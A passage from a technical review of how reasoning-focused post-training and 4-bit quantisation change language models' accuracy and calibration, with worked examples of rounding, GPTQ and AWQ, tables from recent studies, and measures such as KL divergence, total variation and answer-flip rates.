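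One likely cause is the model's existing habits. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three models, including Qwen3-8B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers had the same few high values as right ones. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces. If the model states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the gradient on that value's score is

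$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected calibration reward for stating that value and $J$ is the average over all the values the model states. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 99 responses out of 100 and 50% in the other. The push towards 50% is then about 25 times weaker than if it stated the two values equally often. With 32 responses per question, as in Xi and colleagues' runs, nearly three quarters of the groups would contain no response at 50% at all.

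Wang and colleagues therefore add a round of supervised tuning, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own outcome (1 or 0). At a success rate of 60%, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, which still average 0.6. They train on equal numbers of responses at each target, so that the model learns to use the whole scale. Wrong responses train only the stated confidence, so the model doesn't learn to imitate their reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the averages over eight mathematical and eight general benchmarks were:

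| Further training | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | General accuracy | General ECE | General AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT also improved average ECE and AUROC with four other calibration rewards. But RLCR without CalibSFT still more than halved ECE on mathematics, so habits of stating high confidence seem to hinder learning but not prevent it. Wang and colleagues report that AUROC did not rise during RLCR training, which is hard to reconcile with the increase of 0.10 on their mathematical test sets.

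Xi and colleagues improved a model's calibration without reinforcement learning. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the network's internal numbers just before the answer, to predict whether the answer would be right. On TriviaQA the probe's ECE was 0.015, against 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. They then replaced the stated confidence in the model's own responses with the probe's estimate and fine-tuned the base model on these edited responses. On three other datasets the tuned model's ECE was 0.113, against 0.542 for the original model. However, neither the probe nor the tuned model could detect misconceptions. When the original model gave the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, all the confidence measures stayed high.

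### Rewarding agreement among samples

A model can give the same answer several times and state a different confidence each time. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the pattern of agreement among sampled answers instead of stated confidence. They grouped 16 sampled answers by meaning and used $e^{-H}$ as the confidence, where $H$ is the entropy of the groups. The confidence is 1 when all the answers agree and 0.5 when they split evenly between two meanings.

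Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR) samples eight answers per question during training and adds a second reward to the one for correctness. For a right answer, the second reward is the fraction of the other seven answers that agree with it. For a wrong answer, it is the fraction that disagree. Suppose four answers are right, three share one mistake and one makes a different mistake. Each right answer gets 3/7, or 0.43, each answer with the shared mistake gets 0.71, and the isolated mistake gets 1. Used alone, the second reward would favour varied wrong answers, and accuracy fell to about 3% when the researchers tried this. The correctness reward prevents this collapse, but an isolated mistake can still get more reward than a right answer. The weight on the second reward rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. At 1.2, a right answer that no other sample shares gets 1 in total, while an isolated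 mistake gets 1.2.

Yu and colleagues trained three instruct models on HotpotQA without its passages, then measured average ECE over HotpotQA and three other datasets. The RLCR figures use the confidence stated with a single answer, and the others use agreement:

| Model | Before training | RLVR | RLCR | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.199 | 0.111 |
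| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.184 | 0.130 |

CSR also raised average AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09 over the starting models, and its average accuracy was within two points of RLVR's. Its main drawback is that estimating confidence at the time of use requires 16 answers and a way to judge which of them mean the same thing.

### Which signals reasoning training damages

RLVR's effect on calibration depends heavily on the confidence signal. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that it does little harm when confidence is measured by agreement among samples, since average ECE changed by at most 0.013. Llama's ECE did rise slightly, by 0.01 to 0.05, on the three datasets outside its training while accuracy barely changed, as the sharpening argument predicts. Luo and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of a multiple-choice letter and found almost no change when RLVR followed DPO.

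Stated confidence is more vulnerable. Damani and colleagues' RLVR model stated 100% confidence in nearly every answer, so its percentages were useless for finding errors. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the damage was smaller because Qwen3-8B already stated more than 90% on average and RLVR added only two or three points. In both experiments, ECE fell on the kind of question used in training, where accuracy rose, but increased on other kinds. In Li and colleagues' comparison, confidence at the first token fared worst, but the same model's confidence over a whole solution was the most useful of the three for choosing among answers.

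On this evidence, reasoning training harms some confidence signals, particularly stated confidence on unfamiliar questions, but leaves others nearly intact or makes them more useful for ranking. The evidence comes from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. Longer runs could sharpen answer probabilities much more, especially without a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

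## What quantisation changes

Quantisation introduces rounding errors that make some answers slightly more likely and others slightly less. Unlike post-training, it doesn't push the model's probabilities towards a goal, such as reproducing reference answers or earning a reward. At 8 bits, accuracy and calibration barely change. At 4 bits, accuracy usually falls a little, and the model tends to become more overconfident because its confidence often falls less than its accuracy.

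### Rounding step by step

Suppose a model contains the weights 0.12, −0.50, 0.33 and 0.07. A 4-bit code has 16 possible values, here the whole numbers from −8 to 7. Symmetric rounding spaces its levels evenly around zero and chooses the step between them so that the weight furthest from zero gets the code 7 or −7. With $b$ bits, the step is

$$s = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{b-1}-1} = \frac{0.50}{7} \approx 0.0714$$

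Dividing a weight by the step and rounding to the nearest whole number gives its code. Multiplying the code by the step gives the value that the model will use:

| Weight | Weight ÷ step | Code | Value read back | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.68 | 2 | 0.143 | +0.023 |
| −0.50 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 4.62 | 5 | 0.357 | +0.027 |
| 0.07 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.071 | +0.001 |

The rounding error is at most half a step, which is 0.036 here. With 8 bits, the step would be 0.50/127, or 0.0039, and the largest possible error would be about 0.002.

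A single large weight makes the step larger for all the others. If the second weight were −2.00, the step would be 0.286, and both 0.12 and 0.07 would become zero. Quantisation software therefore usually divides the weights into groups of 64 or 128 and gives each group its own step. Storing a 16-bit step for every 64 weights adds 0.25 bits per weight, so a "4-bit" model uses about 4.25.

Khan, Logesh and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, applied this rule to two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. In the smaller model, the typical error was 0.6% of the typical weight at 8 bits, 11% at 4 bits and 26% at 3 bits. At 4 bits, 16% of the weights became zero.

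### What GPTQ and AWQ add

Rounding to the nearest level handles each weight separately, but a layer's output is a sum of weights multiplied by activations. If all four activations are 1, the original weights above give an output of 0.02 and the rounded ones give 0.071. GPTQ, a method from 2022, rounds the weights one after another and adjusts the remaining weights to offset the error so far.

In a simplified version, the method carries each weight's whole error over to the next. The excess carried to the third weight is 0.023, so the method rounds 0.307 instead of 0.33 and gets the code 4 instead of 5. The four final weights add up to zero, and the error in the output shrinks from 0.051 to 0.02. The full method runs sample text through the model to find which activations tend to be large together, and uses this to spread the corrections over the remaining weights.

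AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation) uses sample text to find the weights that multiply the largest activations. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales their activations down by the same factor. The scaling leaves the product unchanged but makes the rounding error smaller relative to the weight. For example, if AWQ doubled a weight of 0.12 to 0.24, it would round to 0.214, which is equivalent to an original weight of half that, 0.107. The error would be 0.013 instead of 0.023.

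The quantisation literature calls this sample text "calibration data", although it has nothing to do with the calibration of confidence.

### Weights, activations and the attention cache

In a weight-only format such as W4A16, the software converts the weights back to 16 bits for the arithmetic. The error in each weight is the same for every question.

W8A8 also rounds the activations so the chip can multiply 8-bit numbers directly, which is faster. Activations change with every token, and a few are often far larger than the rest. The software usually has to choose their rounding steps while the model runs, and the size of the error depends on the text.

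Cache quantisation rounds the keys and values, which are vectors that the model stores for each earlier token and uses to generate each new one. An error in one token's keys or values can affect every later token, so cache quantisation is riskier in long answers, which are also where it saves the most memory.

### Which answers can change

A model answering a multiple-choice question picks the option with the highest score. The margin, $\gamma$, is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If quantisation changes the top option's score by $\Delta_1$ and the runner-up's by $\Delta_2$, their order reverses when

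$$\Delta_2 - \Delta_1 > \gamma$$

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, show that the model's choice cannot change if every option's score moves by less than $\gamma/2$, where $\gamma$ is the margin between the top two scores. Even if the top score falls and the runner-up rises, each by just under half the margin, the top score stays ahead.

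The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so the margin between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A model that gives two options 51% and 49% has a margin of 0.04, and its choice reverses if the two scores shift by little more than 0.02 in opposite directions. At 95% and 5%, the margin is 2.94, and each score would have to shift by about 1.47.

Across a whole test set, if no score moves by more than $\eta$, the share of questions whose answer changes is at most the share with a margin of $2\eta$ or less. Quantisation should therefore change more answers on hard benchmarks, where margins are often small. Many of these changes do not lower accuracy, because the new answer may be correct or the old one may already have been wrong. Yang and colleagues tested eight instruct models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on six ordinary question sets. They used NF4, a 4-bit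 format whose levels lie closer together near zero. On average, the quantised models gave a different answer from the originals on 13.6% of the questions, but accuracy fell only from 72.3% to 69.5%.

Quantisation can change a model's confidence a lot even when it doesn't change the model's answer. If a model gives 80% to the first of two options, that option's logit is 1.39 higher than the other's. Shifts too small to reverse the order could still shrink this margin almost to zero or nearly double it, putting the model's confidence in the first option anywhere between 50% and 94%.

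At 4 bits, the shifts can also be large enough to overturn wide margins. Khan and colleagues presented each question with its options in eight orders and measured how often the model's choice differed between two orders. In the original 0.6B model, it differed in 72% of comparisons for the questions with the smallest margins and almost never for those with the largest. After plain 4-bit rounding, these figures rose to 79% and 51%, probably because the quantised model had developed a strong preference for the first option, which it chose 78% of the time. The 1.7B model was more stable, and its figure for the questions with the largest margins rose from 2% to 17%.

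A wide margin gives less protection when a model samples its tokens instead of always taking the most probable one. *ReQAT* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models in 4-bit floating-point formats. Where the original model was nearly certain of the next token, such as a digit in a calculation, the quantised model almost always had the same first choice but gave the alternatives more probability. If the chance of sampling the right digit falls from 99.9% to 99.8%, the chance of making no mistake over 1,000 such digits falls from 37% to 14%.

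Lee and colleagues checked this by using the 16-bit model for some tokens and the 4-bit model for the rest. Using the 16-bit model only for the near-certain tokens recovered much of the lost accuracy, while using it only for the uncertain ones helped little.

### Accuracy on short answers and long reasoning

A long answer gives small errors many opportunities to do damage. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen models on the output of its larger R1 model. They used three mathematics benchmarks, one in science and one in programming. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, for the best of the two or three methods they tried in each format:

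| Format | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 48.7% | 63.3% | 71.9% | 74.5% |
| 8-bit weights, activations and cache | +1.0 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| 4-bit weights | −1.4 | +0.6 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| 4-bit cache | −1.3 | −1.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 3-bit weights | −10.7 | −4.5 | −2.8 | −3.2 |
| 3-bit cache | −11.0 | −5.0 | −1.9 | −2.2 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache | −10.3 | −10.4 | −4.5 | −2.3 |

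The gains at 8 bits probably come from picking the best of several noisy results. Below 8 bits, larger models generally lose less accuracy, and losses are larger on harder tasks. With everything quantised to 4 bits, the 32B model lost 4.2 points on AIME competition problems, 1.4 on the mixed problems in MATH-500 and none on GSM8K school problems.

The quantisation method can matter as much as the number of bits. With a 4-bit cache, QuaRot cut the 7B model's accuracy from 63.3% to 6.3% because it could not handle some outliers in that model's keys and values. Another method cut accuracy by only 1.7 points.

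Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, compared six reasoning benchmarks with three general ones that need less reasoning. They quantised only the weights, and also counted the tokens in the models' written reasoning. These are their results for two Qwen3 reasoning models:

| Model | Weights | Reasoning accuracy | General accuracy | Change in reasoning length |
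|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16-bit original | 72.5% | 63.7% | – |
| | 4-bit, plain rounding | 61.2% | 65.3% | +43% |
| | 4-bit, GPTQ | 71.6% | 60.7% | +12% |
| | 4-bit, AWQ | 73.2% | 63.3% | +8% |
| | 3-bit, GPTQ | 67.1% | 61.0% | +49% |
| | 3-bit, AWQ | 45.7% | 60.3% | +276% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16-bit original | 74.8% | 73.0% | – |
| | 4-bit, plain rounding | 75.6% | 72.3% | +43% |
| | 4-bit, GPTQ | 74.6% | 73.0% | +4% |
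| | 4-bit, AWQ | 74.1% | 71.7% | +14% |
| | 3-bit, GPTQ | 74.7% | 71.3% | +19% |
| | 3-bit, AWQ | 68.4% | 68.7% | +33% |

Lian and colleagues conclude that quantisation affects reasoning more than general tasks. For the smaller model, the difference is clear at 3 bits and with plain 4-bit rounding. But with GPTQ or AWQ at 4 bits, reasoning accuracy changed by less than a point in both models, and GPTQ lowered the smaller model's scores more on the general tests than on reasoning. Each benchmark had at most 100 questions, so changes of two or three points could easily be noise.

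The increase in length is more consistent. Plain 4-bit rounding didn't reduce the larger model's reasoning accuracy, but it made the reasoning 43% longer. The quantised models tended to repeat steps and recheck earlier work. The extra length can cancel the gain in speed. On one benchmark the 4-bit Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds and the original 285, although 4-bit weights normally let it generate tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. If an evaluator limits answer length, longer reasoning can also lower measured accuracy because more answers are cut off.

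Liu and colleagues found longer outputs only in formats more aggressive than 4-bit weights, such as 3-bit weights. They tested different models from Lian and colleagues and sampled tokens with some randomness, whereas Lian and colleagues always took the most probable token, which can get a model stuck repeating itself. The 4-bit increases of 4% to 14% with GPTQ and AWQ are also small enough to miss.

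Differences in the sample text used for quantisation also cause studies to disagree. When Lian and colleagues quantised Qwen3-4B with 3-bit GPTQ using Wikipedia articles, its average accuracy was 28% and its reasoning averaged about 30,000 tokens. When they used mathematical reasoning written by the original model, accuracy was 65% and reasoning averaged 12,000 tokens. Models labelled "3-bit GPTQ" can therefore perform very differently, so an evaluator should record the sample text along with the method.

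### Models trained in 4-bit form

Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding during training, so that the model learns weights that still work well after rounding. Lee and colleagues used it to put the weights, activations and cache of a 14B DeepSeek model into a 4-bit format. Accuracy on AIME problems rose from 56.8% to 65.9%. The same amount of ordinary fine-tuning at 16 bits gave 65.5%, so the gain came from the extra training, and the 4-bit format caused almost no loss of accuracy.

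Some developers release their models in 4-bit form. OpenAI's gpt-oss stores most of its weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is a more recent example. According to *Kimi K3*, a profile of the model by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Moonshot used quantisation-aware training from the instruction-tuning stage onwards, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and left some parts, including the attention layers, unquantised.

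A model released in 4-bit form may have no 16-bit original to use as a baseline. Converting the released weights to 16 bits produces a larger file with the same rounded values, so the natural baseline is the released 4-bit model. A comparison with an earlier 16-bit checkpoint would combine the effects of quantisation with those of post-training. Converting the model to a different 4-bit format adds new errors, because the two formats don't represent the same set of values.

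### What happens to confidence

An early study, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024), found that 4-bit GPTQ had small but uneven effects on pretrained models from the BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and LLaMA families. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, the confidence of the four models with about 7 billion parameters in the correct answer fell by 0.6 to 3.1 points. Their confidence in the answer they chose changed by at most 0.3 points. Calibration error tended to rise, though not for every model and test.

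Proskurina and colleagues also found that confidence changed most on questions where the original model had been least sure. Quantisation would produce this pattern even if it disturbed the scores equally on every question, because the same change in scores shifts a confidence near 50% more than one near 100%. If the gap between the scores of two options grows by 0.3, a confidence of 50% becomes 57%, but a confidence of 95% becomes only 96%.

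*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) likewise found only minor changes in average confidence, with 4-bit models slightly less confident in most cases.

Yang and colleagues provide broader evidence from 72 combinations of eight models and nine datasets. With NF4, accuracy fell in 84.7% of the combinations, the Brier score worsened in 81.9% and ECE in 66.7%. Most of the increases in ECE were small, and the average change was 0.012 on three of the datasets and 0.015 on the other six. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison of base and instruct models, post-training raised ECE by 0.13, about ten times as much. The models and tests differ, but 4-bit quantisation with a reasonable method appears to harm calibration much less than post-training does.

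### Separating lost accuracy from changed confidence

When a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, a change in its ECE has two parts:

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{ECE} = \Delta\,\mathrm{confidence} - \Delta\,\mathrm{accuracy}$$

Khan and colleagues' two models show how differently these parts can behave. Each model answered 1,200 questions from four benchmarks in all eight option orders, and the probability of the chosen letter served as confidence:

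| Model | Bits | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 0.676 | 0.494 | 0.182 | 0.687 |
| | 8 | 0.670 | 0.487 | 0.183 | 0.683 |
| | 6 | 0.679 | 0.512 | 0.167 | 0.686 |
| | 4 | 0.683 | 0.351 | 0.332 | 0.560 |
| | 3 | 0.767 | 0.254 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.240 | 0.777 |
| | 8 | 0.910 | 0.670 | 0.240 | 0.778 |
| | 6 | 0.926 | 0.683 | 0.242 | 0.782 |
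| | 4 | 0.902 | 0.618 | 0.284 | 0.750 |
| | 3 | 0.617 | 0.266 | 0.351 | 0.495 |

At 4 bits, the smaller model's ECE rose by 0.150, with lower accuracy accounting for 0.143 of the rise and higher confidence for 0.007. In the larger model, lower accuracy alone would have raised ECE by 0.056, but a slight fall in confidence offset 0.012 of that. At 3 bits, both models were close to guessing, yet mean confidence rose by 0.09 in one and fell by 0.30 in the other, so rounding evidently has no fixed effect on confidence.

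These are severe cases, because the models are small and plain rounding is the crudest method. Part of the damage was a preference for certain answer positions rather than lost knowledge. Khan and colleagues averaged the 4-bit 0.6B model's probabilities over four option orders, so that each option appeared once in each position. This raised accuracy from 35% to 48% and reduced ECE to 0.087, but left the model underconfident, with a mean confidence of 39%.

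Yang and colleagues' results for the six ordinary question sets show a milder version of the same contrast. They report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers, so the overall confidence figures here are approximate, calculated by combining the two. The original models had a mean confidence of about 80.5% and an accuracy of 72.3%. NF4 lowered confidence to 79.7% and accuracy to 69.5%, so overconfidence grew by two percentage points. GPTQ, using random questions as sample text, lowered accuracy slightly further, to 68.8%, but confidence fell to 76.8%, so overconfidence hardly changed.

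GPTQ lowered the models' confidence by nearly four points, which an evaluator who looked only at ECE might miss. With both methods, the gap between average confidence on right and wrong answers also shrank from 13.5 to 12.5 points, so confidence separated the two slightly less well. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) examines whether this kind of loss is greater in some subject areas than in others.

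### Why abstention thresholds need setting again

If a system declines to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold, an error guarantee calculated for that threshold before quantisation no longer applies afterwards. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes et al., 2026) describes a standard way to set the threshold. The developer runs the model on held-out questions with known answers and counts the errors among the answers that each possible threshold would allow. The developer then picks the least strict threshold for which an upper confidence bound on the error rate stays within a chosen limit, such as 10%. The guarantee holds only if future questions and their confidence scores resemble the held-out ones, and after quantisation the scores come from a different model.

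Suppose that, with a confidence threshold of 0.9, the original model answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 30 wrong. If quantisation leaves the confidences unchanged but adds 18 errors to those answers, the system's error rate rises from 5% to 8%, although it declines as often as before. If quantisation instead lowers every confidence slightly, the system may answer only 500 questions and decline many that it would have got right, which its error rate would not show. To detect both problems, a developer would need to monitor both the error rate and how often the system declines.

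Yang and colleagues tested a related decision on SQuAD 2.0, where the model has to judge whether a passage contains the answer to a question. After 4-bit GPTQ with Wikipedia text, the eight models agreed with their originals on only 74% of the questions on average, and the share they judged answerable moved by 23 points. To reduce this, the researchers propose Doubt-Preserving Quantization, which changes only the sample text that GPTQ uses. It scores each candidate question by

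$$b = 1 - (p_1 - p_2)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the original model's two highest probabilities, so nearly undecided questions score close to 1. In the version that worked best on SQuAD 2.0, three quarters of the 128 samples are high-scoring questions and the rest are generic. Agreement rose to 85%, and the shift in the share judged answerable fell to 10 points.

Llama 3.2 1B dominates these averages. Without it, the same version reached 94% agreement and the share shifted by only 0.9 points, which implies a shift of about 73 points in that model alone. An old threshold would be useless to a developer whose model behaved like Llama 3.2 1B, even if the average over many models looked harmless.

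The best sample text also depends on the task. On the six ordinary question sets, the version that did best on SQuAD 2.0 agreed with the original models 82% of the time, against 86% for NF4. With AWQ instead of GPTQ, Wikipedia text gave better accuracy and ECE on SQuAD 2.0 than the doubtful questions did.

A quantised model still needs a new threshold after a new temperature is fitted, because temperature does not change the model's choices and so cannot undo a reversed decision. Yang and colleagues found that a fitted temperature brought the quantised models' ECE below the original models', by 0.05 to 0.10 on average. They had not fitted a temperature to the original models, so the difference mostly reflects how overconfident those models already were.

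Salem and colleagues report that their own method, which sets separate thresholds for groups of questions, remained robust under quantisation. The method is very cautious. On a science test with an unquantised Qwen3-4B, it answered 48% of the questions, compared with 85% for the standard method, and only 1.8% of its answers were wrong, against a limit of 10%. With an error rate that far below the limit, a method can lose a little accuracy and still stay within it. The standard method had a smaller margin and, with 586 held-out questions, exceeded the limit in 11% of trials instead of the intended 5%, even without quantisation.

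### Does post-training make a model more sensitive?

Post-training could make a model more or less sensitive to rounding. The most direct test would be to quantise a base model and its tuned version in the same way, but none of these studies does so. Proskurina and colleagues quantised pretrained models, and Yang and colleagues quantised instruct models. Liu and colleagues quantised reasoning models, as did Lian and colleagues.

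Post-training could make a model either more or less robust to quantisation. Preference training and reinforcement learning sharpen the model's probabilities, which widens the margins between its answers. Wider margins protect the answers only if the rounding errors in the scores do not grow in the same proportion. Post-training also changes many weights only slightly, and 4-bit rounding can erase these small changes. In the first example of rounding, a base weight of 0.33 that tuning raised to 0.34 would still get the code 5.

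The closest evidence is Liu and colleagues' comparison of two 32B reasoning models. QwQ-32B learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's model learned by imitating a stronger model. Quantising the weights to 3 bits lowered QwQ's score on AIME problems by 15.0 points and the DeepSeek model's by 10.0. Quantising the cache to 3 bits lowered their scores by 16.7 and 8.3 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning produces more specialised and therefore more fragile behaviour. However, the models also differ in developer and training data, so the kind of training may not explain the gap.

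A proper test of whether post-training makes a model more sensitive to quantisation would compare the base and tuned versions, each at 16 bits and at 4 bits. If quantisation raised ECE by 0.01 in the base model and by 0.04 in the tuned one, the extra 0.03 would be the sensitivity added by post-training.

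## Measuring how far a modified model has moved from its baseline

An evaluator can measure how far a modified model has moved from its baseline by giving both models the same text and comparing their next-token probabilities. This comparison needs no answer key and can detect changes that leave the accuracy score the same. However, it doesn't show whether the model got better or worse, or whether its calibration changed.

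### Three measures on the same text

The text has to be fixed in advance, because two models that choose different tokens are soon continuing different texts. The evaluator lets the baseline write the text, or takes an existing one, and feeds it to both models. At every position the two models have then read the same prefix. Let $p(v)$ be the baseline's probability for next token $v$, and $q(v)$ the modified model's. Two common measures of distance are KL divergence and total variation:

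$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}, \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|$$

*Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) explains total variation as the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It lies between 0 and 1. KL has no upper limit and becomes large when the modified model gives very little probability to a token the baseline considers likely. A third measure depends only on whether the two models have the same most probable token at a given position. If they don't, the position is a token flip.

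Here are two positions in a text, each with three possible next tokens:

| Position | Baseline | Modified model | KL | TV | Token flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | big 0.48, large 0.42, huge 0.10 | big 0.43, large 0.47, huge 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.05 | yes |
| 2 | city 0.90, town 0.06, place 0.04 | city 0.80, town 0.12, place 0.08 | 0.037 | 0.10 | no |

At the first position, total variation is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/2, and KL is 0.48 ln(0.48/0.43) + 0.42 ln(0.42/0.47). The distribution at the second position changed more by both measures, but its most likely token stayed the same because it had a wide lead. Evaluators average each measure over all positions, which here gives a KL of 0.021, a total variation of 0.075 and a token-flip rate of 50%. A real comparison needs thousands of positions. *Shifter Quantization* (2026) uses 147,900, following the standard procedure of llama.cpp, a program for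 running models locally. That procedure reports KL and "top-1 agreement", which is one minus the token-flip rate.

### Answer flips need an answer key

An answer flip is a question that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, first described how quantisation can change many answers without changing accuracy. If a share $L$ of all questions goes from right to wrong and a share $G$ from wrong to right, accuracy changes by $G - L$, but the answer-flip rate is $G + L$. An 8-bit version of the Yi 6B chat model had exactly the original's accuracy on MMLU, 62.95%, with an answer-flip rate of 3.62%. Both $L$ and $G$ were 1.81%. Another 1.6% of questions went from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't count as an answer flip.

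Losses and gains nearly cancel, even though a changed right answer always becomes wrong and a changed wrong answer on a four-option question can still land on either of two other wrong options. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the smaller margins of wrong answers, which make them more likely to change. In Llama 2 70B, 4-bit quantisation changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones, or 3.2% and 4.9% of all questions. About half of the changed wrong answers became right, more than the third expected by chance, probably because the correct option was often the model's second choice. Accuracy therefore fell by only 0.8 points, although 5.7% of answers flipped between right and wrong.

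The same cancelling affects perplexity, a standard score based on the average log-probability of the tokens in a text. Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 even when the share of tokens the model predicted correctly fell from 61% to 22%. It can stay that constant only if the noisy probabilities are not rescaled to add up to 1. A real quantised model's probabilities do add up to 1, so noise would change its perplexity more.

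Answer flips may also indicate that a model's open-ended text has got worse. The 4-bit versions of Llama 2 70B scored 6.8 to 7.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.4 for the original. However, an 8-bit version with an answer-flip rate of only 0.26% scored 7.2, so part of the 4-bit versions' drop may be noise in the scoring.

*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports the same pattern in a smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters. A roughly 6-bit copy answered 49.8% of the questions correctly and an 8-bit copy 49.5%, but the two gave different answers to 15.8% of the questions. Identical reruns can also disagree on some answers.

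Neither token flips nor total variation can substitute for measuring answer flips. Replacing "so" with "therefore" is a token flip that may not affect the answer, while changing one digit can make the result of a long calculation wrong. Qamar and colleagues quantised the base model Teuken 7B to 4 bits and tested it on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics. Total variation was 0.56 at the first token after the prompt, but only 4.8% of the answers flipped and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. They scored answers by the likelihood of each option's full text, so a large shift at the first token had little effect on the choice. On a yes-or-no test, two smaller models had no answer flips even at 2 bits, because they answered "true" to every question.

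### From distance to token flips

Published comparisons often give KL, but a user choosing between two quantised models may want to know how many token choices have changed. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how the two are related, using five text collections and 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of alteration were plain rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, quantisation of the attention cache, three methods of pruning (setting weights to zero), removal of whole layers, and random noise in the weights. The text collections were GSM8K, MMLU, a mixture of GSM8K with MMLU questions translated into Portuguese, Wikipedia excerpts continued by the models, and original Wikipedia text.

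The token-flip rate was close to total variation. The median ratio of flip rate to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. So if total variation is 0.10, about 10.5% of the first choices probably changed, with a likely range of 9% to 13%.

KL has to be converted:

$$\text{token-flip rate} \approx \kappa\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The factor $\kappa$ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57, depending on the model and the text, so a KL of 0.01 could correspond to a token-flip rate from 1.3% to 5.7%.

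The square root appears because KL grows with the square of a small change. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.50, moving 0.01 from one to the other gives a total variation of 0.01 and a KL of 0.0002. Moving 0.02 doubles total variation but quadruples KL, to 0.0008. This is because KL is at its minimum when the distributions are identical, and a smooth curve is nearly flat around its minimum. The gap between the top two scores, which determines whether the top token changes, moves in proportion to the change, as total variation does. The rule works up to a KL of about 0.25, which covers most 4-bit models. Beyond that, it increasingly underestimates token flips.

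The factor varies mostly because evaluators average KL over positions before taking the root. Suppose one text has a KL of 0.01 at every position, and another has 0.04 at a quarter of its positions and zero at the rest. Both average 0.01. But if the chance of a token flip at each position is proportional to the root of KL there, the second text has half as many flips, because its average root is 0.05 instead of 0.10. GSM8K is like the second text, since most tokens in a worked calculation are nearly certain. Uncertainty is spread more evenly in Wikipedia text, so the same average KL means more flips there.

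This makes KL unreliable for comparing figures from different reports. Felicio took pairs of copies whose token-flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with more flips had the smaller distance:

| Copies compared | Misordered by KL | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

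The ratio seems to be near 1 because compression shifts a model's scores much as random noise would. A simulation that added random noise to the original models' scores predicted the ratio with a median error of about 3%. No theorem guarantees a ratio near 1. Felicio proves that a first choice can change only if total variation at that position is at least half the gap between the top two probabilities. In the earlier example, the gap at the first position was 0.06, so a change required a total variation of at least 0.03. The resulting limit on the token-flip rate is loose, as the typical copy reached only 16% of it.

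Very small distances are hard to measure. When the software computed scores in 16 bits, the top two tokens were exactly tied at about 1% of positions in a typical case, so a tiny disturbance could change which one ranked first. Computing the final scores in 32 bits removes most of these ties.

### Where the registered tests failed

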